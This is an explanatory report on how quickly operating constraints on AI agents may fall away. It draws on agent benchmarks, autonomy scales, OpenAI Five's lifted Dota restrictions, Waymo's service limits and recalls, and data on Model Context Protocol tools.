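# Will AI systems come to be used with few constraints, and how far off is that?

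## What does it mean for an AI system to work under constraints?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, now usually a large language model, uses software tools to carry out a task instead of only answering a question. Organisations already run agents that process documents, serve customers and write code, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). These agents work under constraints, which are limits such as a fixed list of permitted actions, access to only some of the facts, a short running time, or a person who must approve the important steps. Whether most constraints will disappear, and how soon, depends on both what the systems could handle and what their owners allow, which people often confuse. The answer matters for choosing research, because a method that keeps a system with five permitted actions safe may not work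 for one that can use a whole computer.

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI and Anthropic stress different properties when they define it. Reid and colleagues use a simple test that is enough here, which is whether the system has a loop. In the loop, the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. An operator can also install a checkpoint in the harness that halts the loop until somebody approves.

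### One model in two jobs

Suppose a company gives the same language model two jobs, each with different tools and a different task. In the first, it handles refunds with five tools, which let it look up a customer, look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund, and hand the case to a colleague. In the second, it gets a computer with a web browser and a command line (a window for typing instructions to the computer), and is asked to find out why returns have risen and fix what it can.

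Both jobs resemble published tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a retail service desk with 15 tools, seven of which change records, and gives the agent a written policy to follow. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives models a real operating system and every mouse and keyboard action available to a person.

Either job can be described in five parts. The state of the world is everything true at a given moment that bears on the task. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, such as a returned order record at the desk or a screenshot on the computer. The action set is everything the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. The last two parts are a goal and the number of steps after which the run ends.

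Researchers usually formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for such problems into AI from operations research. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. An observation rule O(o | s′, a) gives the probability that the agent then sees o. A reward rule scores the result and so encodes the goal. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives o and never s itself, so it has to choose on the strength of everything it has seen so far. An ideal reasoner would condense that history into a belief b(s), a probability for each possible state, and revise it after every step:

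b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Suppose a customer claims that a lamp arrived broken, and nine in ten such claims are true. The agent asks for a photograph. If 80 per cent of honest customers and 20 per cent of dishonest ones send a convincing photograph, then receiving one raises the probability that the lamp is broken from 0.90 to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. If none arrives, the probability falls to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The lamp does not change in the meantime, so the transition rule is not needed. Asking gives the agent better information but not certainty. Language models do not run this formula; they work from a transcript of messages and tool results. But they face the same kind of problem, and Xie and colleagues define computer use in these terms.

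### Counting what an agent could do

At each step the refund agent picks one of five tools, so ten steps allow 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences of tool choices. If a trial run takes a minute, a thousand machines can try them all in about a week. If the agent instead had 1,000 commands, which is not many for an ordinary computer, ten steps would allow 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ sequences. At the same pace, a billion machines would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ years to try them all, more than a hundred thousand times the age of the universe. Testers can hope to see most of what the refund agent might do, but with the open computer they only ever see a tiny fraction of the possible runs and have to infer the rest from those.

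The count is crude because it ignores what the agent types into each tool. A refund tool needs an order number, so with 1,000 orders on file, as in the retail half of *τ-bench*, that one tool offers a thousand different actions. A command line offers far more, since a 20-character line drawn from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard can take about 4 × 10³⁹ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but some are short programs, which an agent can use to make tools that nobody listed.

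Real service desks also have more than five tools. Fifteen tools over ten steps give about 577 billion sequences, so testing every sequence is impractical there too. Testing is still manageable because so few outcomes matter. The retail desk of Yao and colleagues allows one return or exchange per delivered order, and they score results mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. By contrast, Xie and colleagues had to write 134 evaluation functions for 369 computer tasks. A narrow action set leaves less to test and makes a wrong result easier to recognise.

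### Five kinds of constraint

The two jobs differ in other ways besides the size of the action set. The limits in the table are typical settings, made up for the example.

| Constraint on | What it limits | Refund desk | Open computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the agent is able to do | Five tools, each reaching one company service | Browser and command line |
| Information | What the agent can observe | One customer's orders, the policy | Any page or file the account can open |
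| Environment | Where its actions take effect | The company's order records | The company network and the public web |
| Duration and resources | Steps, time, money, computing power | Ten steps per case | Several days, within a budget |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person | Refunds above £100 | Payments only |

Each of the desk's tools gives access to one bounded service, so they are narrow-purpose. A browser or a command line is a general-purpose tool because it gives access to an open environment whose contents nobody fixed in advance.

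An operator can change these settings separately. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on customer-management software, an access policy determines which tools the agent gets while the task stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs calculations in the background without supervision and has a calculator as its only tool. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human direction or approval, so this agent has a great deal of autonomy but a tiny action set. Another agent may have many powerful tools but ask before using them.

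Constraints also differ in how firmly they hold. Software enforces some of the rules in *τ-bench*. For example, if the agent enters a payment method that does not belong to the customer, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only as text. The airline policy states how many free bags each class of passenger gets, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. Because the agent can break a written rule, an operator who relies on such rules depends on the model's ability to follow them.

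### Whose limit is it?

When an agent does not do something, the cause may lie with the operator, with the model, or with the people who designed a test.

Operators often permit a system to do less than it can. ExxonMobil runs an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Its developers, Zheng, Dong and colleagues, judge in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) that it can carry out the whole repair from a stated goal. The company still has a supervisor approve consequential steps, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. A system can also lack the capability to make full use of its permissions. In the first *OSWorld* results, from 2024, the models could use every mouse and keyboard action, but the best of them completed about 12 per cent of the tasks, against 72 per cent for people.

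Other constraints are simplifications made for a test. Xie and colleagues stopped each run after 15 steps and worked inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which they could reset after any damage. Yao and colleagues revised each simulated customer's instruction until only one final state of the database was possible. Real customers are vaguer and change their minds. These simplifications make automatic scoring possible, but a good score shows ability only under the simplified conditions.

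One can usually tell whether a limit comes from the operator or the model by changing the settings and keeping the model the same. If the agent then does the job, the limit was the operator's. A single success proves little, though. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed on every repetition. In *τ-bench*, a leading model of 2024 solved about 61 per cent of retail tasks on one attempt but only about 25 per cent on all eight attempts, so an operator has good reason to withhold permission from such a system.

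### What permission cannot lift

An administrator can expand an agent's action set in an afternoon and can lift some limits on its information just as easily, for example by giving a refund agent a tool that reads warehouse records. But an administrator cannot give the agent direct access to what the customer wants. In *τ-bench*, the simulated customers have private instructions, which the agent learns of only through conversation. *τ²-Bench* (2025) extends this setup to technical support for mobile phones, where the agent and the customer both take actions and each observes only part of the situation. Access to the customer's phone would let the agent see more of the situation, but it still would not know what the customer will do next.

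An AI system also cannot know the future. A chess player sees the whole board but does not know how the opponent will reply. Outside games, an agent with every password in a company would still have to guess about prices, accidents and other people's plans. Widening its environment can increase this uncertainty, because more of what matters then depends on strangers. "Minimal constraints" therefore cannot mean perfect information, because no AI system or human worker could meet that standard.

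A more usable definition compares the AI system with a trusted professional. The system works under few constraints when it has general-purpose tools in an open environment, can look up whatever a skilled person in the same job could, runs for as long as the task takes, and needs approval only where that person would. Many constraints remain under this definition, since employees also have budgets, know only part of what their customers are thinking, and need a second signature for large payments. The standard is still demanding because it covers all five kinds of constraint at once. It also depends on the job, so software agents might meet it years before medical ones. It describes only the conditions of work, not how well the system performs under them.

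### Published scales of autonomy

Attempts to grade machine autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. The best-known scale based on theirs is the one for driving automation. At its fourth level, a vehicle drives itself only in specified road and weather conditions.

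Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs every action; a collaborator shares the planning and the work; a consultant gives advice while the agent leads; an approver is needed only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential; an observer can only watch and press an off-switch. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from capability. They deliberately leave out what the agent can access, so an unattended calculator and an unattended agent with a company's bank password both rank at the top. The scale can also mislead about human control, because the "user" may be another AI, and an agent that constantly asks for approval may not be asking a person. Their proposed measurement does not quite match the definition either. An evaluator would increase user involvement round by round until the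 agent reaches a set score, then assign the level based on the least involvement needed. That measures how much help the agent needs, which is a matter of capability, whereas the definition concerns how much involvement the designer built in.

Zheng and colleagues rate AI systems on separate scales for capability and allowed autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns results when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a person invokes each task, through A3, where the agent acts under supervision, to A5, where people set policies and step back. A system's capability level sets the maximum autonomy it can be allowed, and a risk assessment is then used to decide how far below that maximum to stay. The data-repair agent is rated C4 and runs at A3. A second ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports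 a year, is rated C3 and runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because a wrong equipment decision is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

This is the most useful of the scales for asking how fast limits are loosening, because permission can change while capability stays the same. But the cap is doubtful. It bars a C1 tool from ever rising above A1, yet a simple calculator can safely run alone all day, and the paper itself acknowledges that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope. The cap is also only advice, so a careless operator can still set permission above capability. The permission levels mainly describe the human's role and the breadth of the task, and they don't separately rate what the agent may see.

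Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, do count information. They pair an autonomy scale adapted from Feng's group with a five-level scale of "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect. The agency scale runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. They observe that an action's reversibility does not depend on who approved it, so a wrong payment is no easier to recover if a manager signed off on it. But their scale ranks actions by how serious they are and ignores how varied they are. The refund agent with five tools reaches the top level because it issues payments, while an agent free to read the entire web stays at the third.

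Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closer to covering the environment, with separate ratings for autonomy, causal impact, goal complexity and generality. They note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. An agent that only observes gets an impact rating of zero, even if it reads a company's private mail. None of these scales rates duration on its own, so two agents with the same tools and supervision can receive the same ratings even if one must stop after ten minutes and the other may run for a month.

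## How quickly did restrictions fall away in game-playing AI and driverless cars?

Scales of autonomy rate a system at one moment, so they don't show how quickly restrictions fall away. Game-playing AI and driverless cars can show this, because developers in both fields published their systems' limits and then publicly removed some of them. The two records look very different. OpenAI lifted the most conspicuous restrictions on its system for the video game Dota 2 within about three months. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, but it still confines its cars to mapped zones and stopped using freeways altogether in November 2026.

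### From chess to Diplomacy

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and have few moves to choose from. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the average number of legal moves at about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Until 2015, Go programs had beaten professionals only on small boards or with a head start of extra stones. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo won all five games against Fan Hui, the European champion, on a full board with no head start. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

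Poker adds hidden cards. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which in January 2017 beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. Players had stacks of $20,000 and could bet any whole number of dollars up to the full stack, so one decision could offer nearly 20,000 actions. Libratus won about 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). In 2019 their next program, Pluribus, played six-player games against professionals and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, but that guarantee does not hold with six players.

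Both poker programs kept some simplifications. The organisers reset every player's chips to the same amount before each hand, which casinos don't do. When planning, Pluribus also considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time, far fewer than the rules allow.

StarCraft II, a war game played in real time on a partly hidden map, has a much larger action set, which DeepMind put at roughly 10²⁶ possible actions per step. When DeepMind presented its player, AlphaStar, in January 2019, it had beaten each of two professionals 5–0, but it could play only one of the game's three races, on one map. By October 2019 it played all three races on the standard competitive maps and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

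Over the same ten months DeepMind tightened two of AlphaStar's limits. The early version saw everything in its units' view at once, whereas people have to move a camera around the map. The later version also had to use a camera, and it could take no more than 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. DeepMind wanted the contest to test strategy rather than inhuman speed. Such limits are handicaps on a system that could do more, so they don't show what it is unable to do, but they can still make it play worse. In January 2019 a version with the camera lost its only live match against one of the same professionals, although it had also trained for only about a week.

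In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players bargain in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players can see all the pieces but not each other's plans. Cicero could send any text message, subject to filters, so its possible actions were too numerous to count usefully. It played 40 games in an online league, scored more than double the average of its human opponents, and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. League players negotiated only by typing, in five-minute rounds, whereas diplomats and salespeople have weeks to negotiate and must get on with the same people afterwards.

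### OpenAI Five and its list of exceptions

OpenAI Five provides the best record of restrictions being lifted one at a time. Dota 2 sets two teams of five "heroes" against each other on a map where each team sees only what is near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system made about 20,000 decisions in each. In June 2018, OpenAI counted 170,000 possible actions per hero. About 1,000 of these were valid at a typical moment, ignoring the exact point on the ground where an action is aimed. Berner and colleagues later put the number of choices per decision at 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero. The system learned by reinforcement learning, playing against copies of itself and adjusting its behaviour according to a score.

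By June 2018, OpenAI Five had begun to beat amateur teams, but in a cut-down version of Dota 2. The table shows the main restrictions from then until its last professional match, in April 2019. The sources are OpenAI's announcements and the change log that Berner and colleagues published.

| Restriction in mid-2018 | Its fate |
|---|---|
| Both teams play the same five heroes | Gone by July 2018 |
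| No wards (items that reveal part of the map) | Gone by July 2018 |
| No fighting Roshan, a powerful neutral monster | Gone by July 2018 |
| Five invulnerable couriers bring items, where the normal game has one that can die | Gone in August 2018 |
| No Bottle, a refillable healing item | Gone in October 2018 |
| No Divine Rapier, a strong weapon that its owner drops on dying | Gone in November 2018 |
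| No summoned units or illusions | Stayed in part: four items and effects that give a player extra units to control |
| A small pool of heroes | Stayed: 18 in July 2018, 17 of 117 in April 2019 |

When OpenAI announced the July changes, it said many commenters had expected them to take another year. The next restriction to go was the courier rule, which had shaped play more than any other. Five indestructible couriers kept delivering healing items, so the system could attack without pause, and observers complained that this was no longer real Dota. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the team began training with a single courier six days before the page appeared, and that the system lost both of its games against professionals that week, after 51 and 45 minutes. OpenAI thought the system needed more training and did not blame the new rule.

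OpenAI Five went from losing to professionals to beating the reigning world champions mainly by getting better at Dota under nearly the same restrictions. By OpenAI (2019)'s count, it had played about 10,000 years' worth of Dota against itself by August 2018 and about 45,000 by the following April, with eight times the computing power spent on training. On 13 April 2019 it beat the champions, OG, by two games to nil. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) had thought before the match that OG could win only if the restrictions were radically different, and he noted that they were close to those of the previous August. He also pointed out that OG was no longer the strongest team, since one ranking put it 11th.

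A technique the engineers called surgery let them add features so often. They enlarged the neural network to accept a new observation or action, and set the new connections so that the network at first behaved exactly as before. Training then changed those connections if the new information proved useful. The engineers performed surgery more than twenty times in ten months. Where possible, they also phased in a new feature by gradually raising the share of practice games that included it from none to all. They learned to do this from their experience with "buyback", a payment that returns a dead hero to the game at once, which a hand-written script had controlled. When the team gave the network control of buyback in one step, the network used it worse than the script had, and then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused it.

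### The restriction that outlived the project

The system beat the world champions in a version of Dota limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. That is about 15 per cent of the heroes but fewer than one in four billion of the possible match-ups, because each match pits two teams of five heroes against each other. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of teams, and 117 allow about 2.2 × 10¹⁶. A limit that looks modest can therefore remove nearly all of the variety, although most match-ups resemble others, so a player does not have to learn each from scratch.

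OpenAI tried to lift the limit on heroes. Expanding the pool from five to 18 had hardly slowed training, and the team expected the same of further expansion. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the system played the new ones at about the 95th percentile of human players, well short of professional level, and the match was approaching. The team could not say whether the cause was too small a network, poor matchmaking in practice games or simply too little time. It believed the problem was solvable, but OpenAI retired the system from competition before anyone found out. Progress in the summer of 2018 had suggested that the system would play the full game within a year or so. It did not, though perhaps only because OpenAI had got what it wanted from the project.

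Some limits were not on the list. Scripts still chose the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and they also controlled the courier. Berner and colleagues thought the system would eventually have played better without these scripts, but it was already winning. Engineers commonly leave the remaining restrictions in place once a system does its job, because those restrictions no longer cause enough trouble for anyone to remove them.

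After the match, OpenAI let the public play the system to look for weaknesses. Over four days it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, although 3,140 of those wins were games the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all. Losing about one game in 170 is a very good record, but a car that failed on one journey in 170 would soon be taken off the road.

### Driving without a driver and driving anywhere

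A driverless car works within an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions that may cover the streets it can use, its speed, the weather and the time of day. Its developers claim only that it drives safely under those conditions. A car at level four of the driving automation scale is still limited to such a domain, whereas a level five car could go wherever a competent person could drive.

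American robotaxi services have removed the driver, but they all still operate only under a defined set of conditions. No carmaker appears to be selling a level-five vehicle, which could drive without those limits. Even under those conditions, Waymo keeps remote staff on call who can help a car identify what is in front of it, while the software continues to steer. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the aggregator Head Topics, describes a January 2026 case in which a car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Ride totals do not include how often cars request such help, so they cannot be used to tell whether Waymo's dependence on people is falling.

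### Waymo's map

Waymo's limits have loosened quickly, measured by the number of cities it serves. It offered rides in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta in 2025, InsideEVs reported when the company announced its next markets. By February 2026 it served six cities and provided about 400,000 paid rides a week, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). That spring, InsideEVs reported ten markets and 500,000 rides a week in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and a fifteenth had joined by the autumn.

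The ride count seems to have grown more slowly since the spring. In the autumn, UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* still gave it as "more than 500,000", though Waymo may just not have published a new number. The company's target for the end of 2026 was a million.

Each new city is also another bounded zone. San Diego opened with about 50 square miles and Nashville with about 60. In Los Angeles, the service covered 210 square miles before it expanded in November 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The whole county is roughly 4,000 square miles. The number of cities therefore tells us how fast Waymo can set up a working service in new places, but much less about whether its cars could manage without a zone.

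Some airport restrictions on driverless cars have little to do with how well the cars drive. Waymo has served Phoenix's airport for years, and its *2025 year in review* (2025) reports permits for the San José and San Francisco airports. Los Angeles International was still closed to Waymo in November 2026. An airport representative had said that Waymo would have to wait for a new passenger train, which has been delayed for years and will open in February 2027 at the earliest.

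Weather is the least settled part of the domain. InsideEVs described Detroit as the first planned market with regular ice and snow, and Waymo has tested in northern Michigan to prepare for it. Denver, which also has snowy winters, opened before Detroit, but only in September, so its public service has not yet run through a whole winter. In May 2026 Waymo introduced a new vehicle that it says copes better with extreme weather. Rain has already caused trouble. In April an empty car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep, slowed down, and drove into it anyway. Waymo responded by removing roads with a high flood risk from its service areas, which made its domain smaller.

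### A year on the freeway

Freeways were the largest addition by road type. Waymo began selling freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2025. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* described a service area there of more than 260 square miles at the time. By the end of the year, Waymo also offered freeway rides in Los Angeles and Phoenix, and it planned to add more cities in 2026.

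In April 2026 a driverless car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a ramp. Head Topics counts at least 13 times that cars entered closed construction zones within five weeks, in two of Waymo's areas. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that Waymo restricted its freeway driving, that more cars entered work zones in the Bay Area in May, and that the company recalled thousands of vehicles. A recall like this usually means a software change, and the cars can keep working while engineers prepare it.

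In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and that a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. It called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One recall concerned closed lanes, for which Waymo had not finished a remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, for which Waymo had completed an update on 6 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Rivers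 (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, which would be the entire fleet, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871.

Waymo has found it just as hard to make its cars stop for school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall in December 2025. In November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it was fully in place, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations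 since March.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also showed that a fleet running the same software can make the same mistake in dozens of places at once. Driverless cars stalled at dead traffic lights and blocked streets, one emergency vehicle waited 40 minutes, and people had to go out and retrieve at least 63 of the cars. Quartz (2026) reports that over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, a group of Waymo's cars in the same city sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out.

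None of this shows that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, while its fleet was growing, but also that Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. About 80 per cent of the crashes reported in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1 per cent caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Despite this good average, it lost permission to use freeways because the regulator acted on a particular kind of failure that kept recurring.

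### Limits that engineers choose

Other autonomous systems have kept their limits too. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most deployed autonomous systems still run under significant constraints on their environment, the people they deal with, or what they do. This is weaker evidence than a survey would be, because it rests on 11 case studies and the judgement of 30 workshop participants, most of them academics who study how to verify such systems, with no count of deployed systems. The workshop, held in June 2024, also predates most of the recent growth in software agents.

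In one of their examples, a hospital triage system takes real measurements and input from real clinicians, but nobody had yet evaluated it with real patients, and a clinician makes the final decision. In another, a maintenance robot on a solar farm works behind a fence and meets hardly anyone. Household robots, by contrast, must cope with adults, children and pets. One group at the workshop rated how much each system needed checking for six properties, including safety, security and fairness. A factory robot rated much lower than driverless cars, which rated high on all six because they move among people in a fairly open environment.

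Farrell and colleagues argue that many of these limits are deliberate and appropriate, because they make a system safe enough to certify and use. If they are right, some limits will remain even when systems become much more capable. A solar farm would keep its fence even if the robot became much cleverer, because the fence is cheap and works. The argument is weaker where a limit costs the system's owner money. Waymo, for example, wants to return to freeways because passengers want faster journeys.

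### Which precedent fits office work?

Berner and colleagues expect their method to work in any contest between two sides, where one side's gain is the other's loss, that a computer can simulate in parallel hundreds of thousands of times. Dota meets these conditions. Its rules are exact, a lost practice game uses only computing time, and the score is never in dispute. The training simulator is also the game itself, so nothing changes when the system plays a live match. OpenAI (2019) conceded that so much experience can be impractical to gather outside a game or simulation, although it had also trained a system in simulation to control a robotic hand and run that system successfully on a physical robot.

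Software work is much like game-playing. An agent can write a program, run it against automatic tests, throw away the result and start again. Its owner can copy the whole working environment and restore it after a disaster. The tests provide a score, though an incomplete one, because a program can pass them all and still do something its user did not want. The resemblance ends when the agent works on a live system, where a mistake such as deleting a customer database can do real harm, as a driverless car's crash can.

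Most office work has fewer of a game's advantages. A manager who asks for a "good" report has given no scoring rule. An agent can redraft a letter many times before sending it, but can't undo it once the recipient has read it. Developers can simulate customers and colleagues for practice, but these simulations, like simulated roads, only approximate the real thing.

Office work also lacks some of the obstacles that have slowed driverless cars. Mistakes seldom injure anyone, and in most cases no regulator has to approve an agent before a company uses it or can suspend every copy of it within a week. Companies also don't have to build a fleet or open a service city by city. A company that wants its agent to use a web browser can enable this for a thousand employees at once. When the work involves moving money or handling medical records, outsiders bear more of the risk, which makes it more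 like driving.

The hero pool may also be too gloomy a precedent. OpenAI Five knew only Dota and had to learn each hero through practice. A language model has broad knowledge from its training text and can often use an unfamiliar tool after reading its instructions, so expanding its set of actions doesn't necessarily require months of extra training. Waymo's record is still a reason for caution. Its cars had driven an enormous number of miles, yet they came off the freeways because of a closed lane, which most human drivers handle without thinking.

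The two histories therefore suggest that limits on an AI agent could loosen at different speeds for different parts of the same job. An agent that writes code in a disposable copy of a company's systems is more like the Dota-playing AI, and its owner could remove most limits within months. If the same agent has permission to change the live systems, driverless cars are the closer comparison. Its limits would probably loosen over years, one area at a time, and the owner might well restore some of them after a run of similar mistakes.

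## What can today's AI agents act on?

An agent can act only through its tools, so how closely its work resembles a game or a public road depends on what those tools can reach. To use a tool, the agent's language model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and gives its inputs. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form, then runs the tool and returns the result.

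At the refund desk, the model might write a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount of £35. The harness would run this call at once, because only refunds above £100 need approval. It would hold a call for £350 until someone approved it. If the model wrote a call to a tool that nobody had connected, such as one for changing a customer's password, it would get back only an error.

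A general-purpose tool is harder to police this way. A command-line tool takes a line of text as its only input. The harness can confirm that the input is text, but that check doesn't show what will happen when the computer runs it. An operator can block particular commands, but a short program can often get the same result without them.

### A common standard for tools

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Without a shared standard, connecting ten agent products to a hundred services could take a thousand separate integrations. MCP reduces that to 110, because each product and service has to support the standard only once.

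A service publishes its tools through a small program called a server, and the agent's harness contains a client that communicates with it. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The client then passes the model's calls to the server and the results back to the model, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification sets out. The tools can range from a simple search box to control of a whole computer.

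Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, a server can limit the tools it returns to those a caller's credentials allow, so two employees using the same agent may be able to take different actions with it. The specification requires servers to check inputs and control access, but it only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the design of any approval step to each product's developer. It also warns clients not to rely on a server's description of how its tools behave unless they trust the server, since a harmful tool could be labeled harmless.

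A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made it easier for a server to pause a call to ask for confirmation. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the database company Supabase said it would use this before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. The release also moved support for long-running work out of its experimental stage.

The announcement also reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building MCP clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times that at the start of the year. Developers and their automated systems can download the same kit many times, so neither figure measures the number of people or actions. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, gave a more direct measure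 in the announcement, saying that agents now make nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries. Its customers are mostly software engineers, though, so other businesses may see a much smaller share.

### What 177,000 public tools do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what these tools do. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. He narrowed 73,338 candidates to 19,388 verified servers, which together offered 177,436 tools.

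A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools by whether they are narrow-purpose or general-purpose, and by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein then matched 3,854 of the servers to download counts from npm and PyPI, the two main sites that distribute such software.

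| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| Narrow-purpose | 86% | 55% |
| General-purpose | 14% | 45% |

Action tools rose from 27 per cent of downloads to 65 per cent over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, which account for more than half of all downloads, they rose from 21 to 71 per cent. The first action tools to become popular each worked with a single program or service. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer later overtook them.

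The direction of the trend is clear, but its starting point is weak. Anthropic released the protocol only in November 2024, and in January 2025 all the servers together had about 80,000 downloads, compared with 14 million in February 2026. Part of the rise may just reflect a new standard gaining the tools that people had wanted from the beginning. Stein also read each server's documentation only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so his trend reflects changes in which servers people downloaded and misses tools that developers added to or removed from a server over time.

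Downloads also don't directly measure what agents do. Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, a download counts as 90 per cent action, even if the agent only reads files. Some developers download a server and try it only once. Some agents use a server heavily without any download, because the service runs it remotely or a chatbot company has already built in the connection. The figures also leave out companies' private tools. Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out, rather than what businesses run every day.

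### Why a few general tools get half the downloads

General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, although they make up only 14 per cent of published tools. Their share of published servers stayed at about 21 per cent.

The gap is not very surprising, because every company that wants agents to use its service has a reason to publish its own narrow tool, while one good browser tool can serve nearly everybody. Suppose a thousand companies each publish a server, and each server gets 100 downloads from that company's customers. A single browser server with 100,000 downloads would then account for half of all downloads but only one of the 1,001 servers. The number of published tools depends mostly on how many services there are and how easy it is to write tools for them.

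Tools now take very little work to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026, and he thinks his method misses many cases. The number of public tools rose about 36-fold in that time, which probably exaggerates how much more agents can do, because many of the new tools must duplicate older ones or go unused. When agents write tools for other agents, nobody has to wait for a programmer to extend what agents can do. If agents start writing tools privately as they need them, public counts like Stein's will stop being informative.

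The shift towards general-purpose tools matters more for safety than the count does, because 94 per cent of downloads of general-purpose servers involved some ability to act. Perception tools, by contrast, mostly stayed narrow. Agents therefore often change things in open environments, which are the hardest to test.

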